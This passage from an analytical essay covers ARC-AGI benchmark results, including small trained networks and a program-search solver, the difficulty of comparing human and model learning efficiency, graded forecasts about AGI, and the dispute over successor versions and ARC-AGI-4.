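In the worked puzzle from the first section, an early guess might correctly repaint the 5s as 1s but leave the old pair of 1s in place. A later revision could erase the pair. The rule exists only in the network's weights and the puzzle's tag, not as a written statement.

A further experiment suggests that repeated revision may not be necessary. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes an ordinary transformer, the type of network behind most language models, trained from random weights in an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. Without revising its answers, it scored 44% on the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-1 and 7% on ARC-AGI-2, about the same as TRM. Training and answering together cost 67 cents.

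The developer then changed one thing at a time to see what mattered:

| Change | Score on ARC-AGI-1 |
|---|---|
| None | 44% |
| Training to predict the input grids as well as the outputs | about 40% |
| Marking each cell's place in a single sequence, instead of its position in three dimensions | 24% |
| Removing the tag for each puzzle | 24% |
| Training a separate network on each puzzle | 20% |

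Part of the improvement came from showing the network which cells are near each other, which GPT-4 had also had difficulty identifying. The developer had earlier put much more emphasis on predicting the inputs. *New Pareto Frontier on ARC-AGI*, which describes a previous version, credited predicting the inputs with a large saving in time and cost, but the newer version scored slightly better without it.

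The developer also disputes that TRM is tiny. Its tags contain more than 100 million adjustable numbers in addition to the seven million weights, so it partly resembles a lookup table. The developer considers it premature to credit the success of HRM and TRM to repeated revision, as the foundation had done. An ordinary transformer scored equally well, which is a good reason for doubt but doesn't show that revision was useless in TRM.

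CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, uses the least training data of all. For each puzzle, it trains a new network with 76,000 weights on that puzzle alone, which takes about 20 minutes on a consumer graphics card. The goal of training is the shortest description of the puzzle. A network that has captured the rule can reproduce most of the output cells, so the description needs to include only the network and whatever it gets wrong, which takes less information than listing every cell. Liao and Gu used ordinary training to shorten this description, without searching through possible programs.

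CompressARC solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and 4% in ARC-AGI-2. The transformer also scored 20% on ARC-AGI-1 when it trained on each puzzle separately, so more than half of its 44% score depended on learning from many puzzles together. Its developer accepts that training on all the test puzzles at once gives the network an advantage over people, who see only a few other puzzles first.

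These results show that deep learning doesn't always need millions of examples. After training on about a thousand puzzles, a network solved 44% of ARC-AGI-1, within 20 points of the online workers. But the small networks scored only 4% to 8% on the harder puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, compared with 66% for people.

### AlexNot, a solver with no training data

Case and Danger built AlexNot, an evolutionary program search, to find out how far a system could get without deep learning. Like CompressARC, it looks for the shortest description of a puzzle, but it writes the description as a readable program. Hand-written pattern detectors guide which changes it tries. AlexNot keeps several possible answers, each with an estimated probability, instead of only the best one.

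It scored 13.33% on ARC-AGI-2, higher than TRM and the 67-cent transformer. It cost $0.000035 per task, less than one five-thousandth of the cost of NVARC, which won the 2025 contest. It could work through all 240 hidden tasks in under five minutes on the contest's computers.

AlexNot needed no training examples, but its developers wrote its operations and detectors, including ones for the core knowledge that ARC assumes. In terms of Chollet's formula, they supplied as prior knowledge much of what a network would learn from experience. A low training cost can leave out a large amount of human work, as it did for Wind's program in 2020. Case and Danger present AlexNot as evidence that adding symbols could make other systems cheaper and easier to inspect, but they don't recommend a return to purely symbolic AI.

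### How much experience is behind an answer?

The claim that people are more efficient than AI systems is strongest on training data. No system trained only on ARC comes close to people on ARC-AGI-2, and the commercial models that beat people were first trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. The claim no longer holds for the cost of solving a grid puzzle or the number of moves used in a game. It still holds for the cost of playing a game, where Astra cost at least ten times as much as a paid tester.

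It is hard to say how much more experience the models needed. The published cost per task includes training for the small networks but omits pretraining for language models. The developer of the 67-cent transformer argues that this hides the main expense, which can include heavy practice on similar puzzles. But counting all of the pretraining would overstate the expense of learning to solve the puzzles, because most of the text has nothing to do with colored grids and the same training also lets the model translate, write programs and answer medical questions.

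Chollet's formula would count only the relevant part of a model's training, but nobody can measure how large that part is, and companies don't publish how many ARC-like puzzles they have used.

People are just as hard to assess, because an adult who starts an ARC game has spent decades looking at objects, moving them around and working out what other people want, and has probably played video games. Evolution may also have supplied some of the core knowledge before birth. A language model has to get the same knowledge from training data, mostly text. Counting that data against the model while ignoring a person's childhood makes the efficiency gap look larger than it is.

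A better comparison would use a model that had never practiced the format. The closest example is Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 42.4% on the public games in PRO-LONG, where it could run code. The score depends on how few moves a system needs, so Opus 4.6 must have learned some of the games at close to a human pace, without the months of possible practice that later models had.

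## Dated predictions and the dispute over successor versions

Most claims about ARC came without a date or a number, which makes them hard to grade. Marcus argued in a 2022 essay that deep learning was hitting a wall, but he did not say when this would become evident. According to The Decoder, Chollet held that simply scaling up models had run its course, but he set no deadline either. A few forecasts were more specific.

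### The forecasts and what happened

When the ARC Prize contest launched in June 2024, its organizers made a forecast of sorts, declaring that progress toward AGI had stalled and that new ideas were needed. ARC Prize (2024) later called the contest a million-dollar experiment to test the need for new ideas.

Supporters of scaling rarely made predictions about ARC itself, so the table includes some of their forecasts about AI in general. It also includes a forecast from *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by the consultancy Forrester.

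| Who | When | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | March 2021 | Within five years, programs that can think would read legal documents and give medical advice | Programs do both; people still dispute whether they think |
| Elon Musk | March 2024 | AI would probably be smarter than any single person in 2025 | Wrong |
| ARC Prize | June 2024 | Progress toward AGI had stalled and needed new ideas | Wrong about the stall, partly right about the ideas |
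| Ryan Greenblatt | June 2024 | His system would reach 70% on ARC-AGI-1 with about two million programs per puzzle | Nobody tried it |
| Mike Knoop | 2024 | The same approach would need over 100 million programs per puzzle to beat ARC-AGI-1 | Nobody tried it |
| Chollet | December 2024 | o3 might score under 30% on ARC-AGI-2, and a smart person over 95% | o3 scored about 3%; people averaged 66% |
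| Marcus | December 2024 | AI would manage fewer than eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027 | Open |
| Chollet | February 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 would last about a year | Under seven months with the Provider Adapter; open with the Standard harness |
| ARC Prize | Before March 2026 | Models would need substantially more moves than people, even in games they solved | Wrong about the best models |
| Chollet | Before September 2026 | AGI in the early 2030s | Open; he has since moved the date closer |
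| Forrester | Before September 2026 | "Competent AGI" between 2026 and 2030 | Forrester says it has arrived |

The claim that progress had stalled soon proved wrong. OpenAI released its first reasoning models three months after the launch, and the o3 preview scored above 85% before the end of the year. The best contest score also rose from 33% to 55.5%. ARC Prize knew of at least seven well-funded startups that had shifted their priorities to work on ARC, so the contest may have caused some of this progress.

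The claim that AGI requires new ideas is harder to grade because there is no rule for what counts as a new idea, so the organizers could repeat it after any success. Test-time training and reasoning models raised ARC scores far more than larger networks had, which supports the organizers. On Hacker News, however, the user ACCount37 argued that larger models with more test-time compute usually solve these tests eventually. ARC Prize still maintained its claim in December 2025.

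Chollet made his forecast about ARC-AGI-2 in the announcement of o3's results. He was right that o3 would do badly, though even his low figure was too high. His figure for people looks high compared with the foundation's panel results, although "a smart person" does not necessarily mean an average member of the public. He did not predict how long the benchmark would stay difficult for models, which turned out to be little more than a year.

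His estimate for ARC-AGI-3 was too cautious. In the February post, which another user quotes in the discussion under intenex's comment, he added that scores would rise fast if the big companies targeted the benchmark. After GPT-6 Astra's launch, he wrote that progress had been about twice as fast as he had expected. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that he also moved his predicted date for AGI earlier.

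One benchmark is weak evidence for changing that date, especially as Chollet had warned that the result would depend on how hard companies targeted it. The estimate may also prove about right on a stricter reading. According to Faisal, the best score with the Standard harness in early December 2026 was 81.2%, by Claude Fable 5.2. More than two months then remained of the year that Chollet had allowed.

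Musk's forecast failed by ARC's measure. In December 2025 the best tested systems scored about 54% on ARC-AGI-2, while the foundation's human panel had averaged 66%. Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 prediction, which opens Marcus's 2022 essay, also failed. He said that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years and that hospitals should stop training new ones. Altman did better by naming particular jobs that programs would do.

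Marcus made his forecast as a bet with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI. One of the bet's ten tasks is to learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours and to solve original puzzles in it. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 make success at this task look much more likely than it did in 2024, but many video games have three-dimensional worlds and require quick reactions. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten.

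Forrester graded its own forecast by a lenient standard. It defined competent AGI as AI that works within a specific domain under close supervision, which leaves out most of what people mean by "general".

Other claims included a number but could not be tested. *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) repeats Chollet's remark that OpenAI had set back progress toward AGI "by five to 10 years". Chollet thought that language models had drawn researchers away from other approaches. Nobody can observe how those approaches would have done with the same money and attention.

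### How long each version lasted

The table measures the time from each version's launch to the first score of at least 90% on its semi-private tasks. The dates for ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 come from ARC Prize's results page.

| Version | Launch | First score of 90% or more | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | December 2025 (GPT-5.2 Pro, 90.5%) | About 73 months |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 24, 2025 | July 9, 2026 (GPT-5.6, 92.5%) | 15.5 months |
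| ARC-AGI-3 | March 25, 2026 | September 2, 2026 (GPT-6 Astra, 99.9%) | Just over 5 months |

Other choices of test set or harness give different intervals. The o3 preview scored 91.5% on the public tasks of ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024, a year before GPT-5.2 Pro passed 90% on the semi-private ones. The foundation announced the first offline contest score above 90% on ARC-AGI-2 in December 2026, about 20 months after the benchmark's release.

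ARC-AGI-3 is the most sensitive to these choices. In July, about four months after the launch, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) reported in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that their Schema harness had passed 90% on the public games. More than eight months after the launch, no model had reached 90% with the Standard harness.

The intervals would shrink even if AI progress were steady, so the shrinking doesn't show that progress is speeding up. Suppose that AI ability starts at zero in year 0 and rises by 10 points every year. One test requires 60 points and comes out in year 0. A slightly harder test requires 65 points and comes out in year 5. Models pass the easier test in year 6 and the harder one half a year later, so the first test lasts six years and the second lasts a year and a half.

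The three versions of ARC were launched over more than six years, but models passed 90% on all of them within a single nine-month period. In ARC-AGI-1's first years, models were much weaker and the companies building them gave it far less attention. By the time ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 came out, reasoning models existed and companies were already reporting ARC scores.

The intervals also don't distinguish better general reasoning from more practice on similar puzzles. They do show that a very low launch score is a poor guide to how long a test will last. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from about 0.5% to 99.9% in 161 days. Anyone who took the launch score to mean that many years of work remained was wrong, at least for models that can keep their earlier reasoning.

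### The charge of moving the goalposts

Critics object that skeptics respond to every success with a harder test. The user intenex argued that Astra was probably AGI in effect, because it had passed the best-known benchmark for progress toward AGI after the designers repeatedly made it harder. Another user in the same discussion was sure a fourth version of the benchmark would follow.

The ARC Prize foundation answers that it always planned harder versions. It says the series measures the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI, so each version uses tasks that people still find easy and machines find hard. When machines catch up on one kind of task, the designers look for another.

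The dates support this answer. The foundation released ARC-AGI-2 more than eight months before any model reached 90% on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1. It released ARC-AGI-3 more than three months before any model reached that score on ARC-AGI-2. The o3 preview had already passed the contest's 85% target when ARC-AGI-2 came out, but Chollet based his December 2024 estimate for o3 on early results from the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, so work on them had begun before o3 was announced.

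Chollet had also discussed the general problem, known as the "AI effect", in 2019. People say that a task requires intelligence until a computer does it, and then decide that it never did. Chollet argued that because people need general intelligence to become good at chess, observers assume that a machine that plays chess well must have it too. When the machine turns out to be useless at anything else, they decide that it isn't intelligent after all. To address this, he defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, and that definition has hardly changed. ARC Prize now defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can.

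Replacing a test that no longer separates people from machines is therefore reasonable. The charge applies more strongly to changes in what skeptics said the results meant. For example, after o3 did well, Chollet suggested that it was a different kind of system from the language models he had criticized.

The foundation's language also made misunderstanding likely. When it previewed ARC-AGI-3 in 2025, it wrote of the difference between people and machines, "As long as that gap remains, we do not have AGI", quoted in The Decoder's *New ARC-AGI-3 benchmark shows that humans still outperform LLMs*. Strictly, this means only that a system that fails the test is not AGI; a system could pass and still fall short in other ways. But because the benchmark has "AGI" in its name, readers could easily infer that passing it would demonstrate AGI.

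Chollet proposed a stopping point in December 2024. He wrote that AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. This is a good principle, but it has no deadline, and a failed search for such tasks might only mean the designers had run out of ideas.

Both sides could settle more of the dispute by committing themselves before the next version comes out:

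- The foundation could publish the harness, the score and the human success rate that will count as saturation. Requiring most ordinary people to solve a task would be a better standard of "easy" than requiring two successes.
- Skeptics could name the claim they would give up if a model reached that score within, say, a year, and what evidence of special practice would excuse them.
- Supporters of scaling could name a score low enough to change their minds.
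- The designers could set a limit on their search. If a year's work produced no kind of task that most people solve and the best models fail, they would announce that Chollet's condition had been met.

The foundation has so far made part of such a commitment. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that saturating the benchmark would not be "proof of achieving AGI", so its caution in September 2026 reflected a position it had already taken before the result.

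### OpenAI's "AGI era" and the foundation's answer

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, presented GPT-6 Astra as a possible turning point. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, reports that Brockman said it was not unreasonable to believe the AGI era had begun, and closed with "Welcome to the AGI era." Bauschard notes that OpenAI did not officially declare that it had built AGI. Brockman's claim was about how people would later see the moment, and he did not offer a test that Astra had passed.

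OpenAI's launch announcement quoted Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize as saying that Astra was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". On its own site, ARC Prize called the result meaningful progress toward generalization but said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI, because the games have a narrow format, fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to The Next Web.

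The two organizations therefore agreed about the benchmark but disagreed about what to call the model. Part of the disagreement is over the definition of AGI. Users in the discussion under intenex's comment quote two definitions from Altman. One equates AGI with a median person whom a company could hire as a remote coworker. In the other, from a 2023 interview with The New York Times, Altman set a higher bar, saying that he would not consider OpenAI's mission complete if its AI could not discover novel physics.

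Astra's other results were much less even than its ARC scores. Pixel Magazine reports that it tied with GPT-5.6 Sol at 61 points on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 66, but led a broader index from the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI reported in its announcement that Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional work. These results show that a huge gain on ARC-AGI-3 can come with little change elsewhere, which supports the foundation's caution. They don't show that Astra was below human level, because many people would also fail specialized tests like AutomationBench.

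Marcus also denied that success on ARC proved AGI. He expected Astra to do best where answers are easy to verify and to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. He found it "extraordinarily vindicating" that the model built symbolic descriptions of the games, as he had long recommended. His claim of vindication was premature, since he admitted in the same post that he did not know how the system worked. Nothing OpenAI has published shows that its engineers added the symbolic machinery he had asked for.

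### ARC-AGI-4 and the test of invention

The foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it will test what the organizers call the "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas rather than known ones. The choice follows from the foundation's view, stated in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI*, that only people can do open-ended innovation and discovery. After Astra's results, the foundation also said it was considering how to evaluate recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system makes itself or its successors better.

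The premise is already open to dispute. Faisal reports that the organizers themselves pointed to AI's role in proofs about the Navier–Stokes equations and the Riemann hypothesis, and described it as working exhaustively through problems that people had already stated precisely. A mathematician could reply that finding such a proof usually takes new ideas. To measure something different, ARC-AGI-4 will probably have to require more than solving a stated problem, perhaps by having the solver decide which problem is worth solving.

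Invention is also hard to fit into a series of tasks that people find easy. Users in the discussion under intenex's comment wondered whether a model that knew only what people knew in 1899 could arrive at the theory of relativity. That would test invention well, but almost every person would fail. If ARC-AGI-4 required originality on that scale, critics could fairly say that the foundation had abandoned its old standard. The foundation could avoid this problem by asking for small inventions of the kind ordinary people make, such as a new tool or game within a simple world. These would be harder to score than a grid, because there is no single correct answer to compare them with.

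### Whose forecasts did well

Chollet was good at predicting which tests current models would fail. He correctly predicted that o3 would do poorly on ARC-AGI-2, and his low expectations for models on ARC-AGI-3 held for its first months. He and the foundation were worse at predicting how fast models would improve. They announced a stall just before a rapid advance, expected ARC-AGI-3 to last about twice as long as it did with the Provider Adapter, and expected models to keep wasting moves in games they could solve. Chollet acknowledged the error about speed and changed his forecast for AGI.

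Supporters of scaling were right that AI would advance quickly, and Altman's forecast was right about what programs would soon be doing. They did badly when they predicted that machines would surpass people by a particular year, as Musk and Hinton did. Their successes are also weak evidence for scaling alone, because the systems that solved ARC combined larger networks with new training methods and more test-time compute.

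Marcus has made less risky predictions. At the start of 2025, he predicted that AGI would not arrive that year, which was correct by most definitions but safe. His bet with Brundage is a better test because it lists specific tasks and has a deadline. His 2022 warning that deep learning was hitting a wall held up poorly if he meant that progress would soon slow, since scores on ARC-AGI-1 rose from about 5% to 98.5% between 2024 and 2026. It held up better as a warning that larger models and more data would not be enough.
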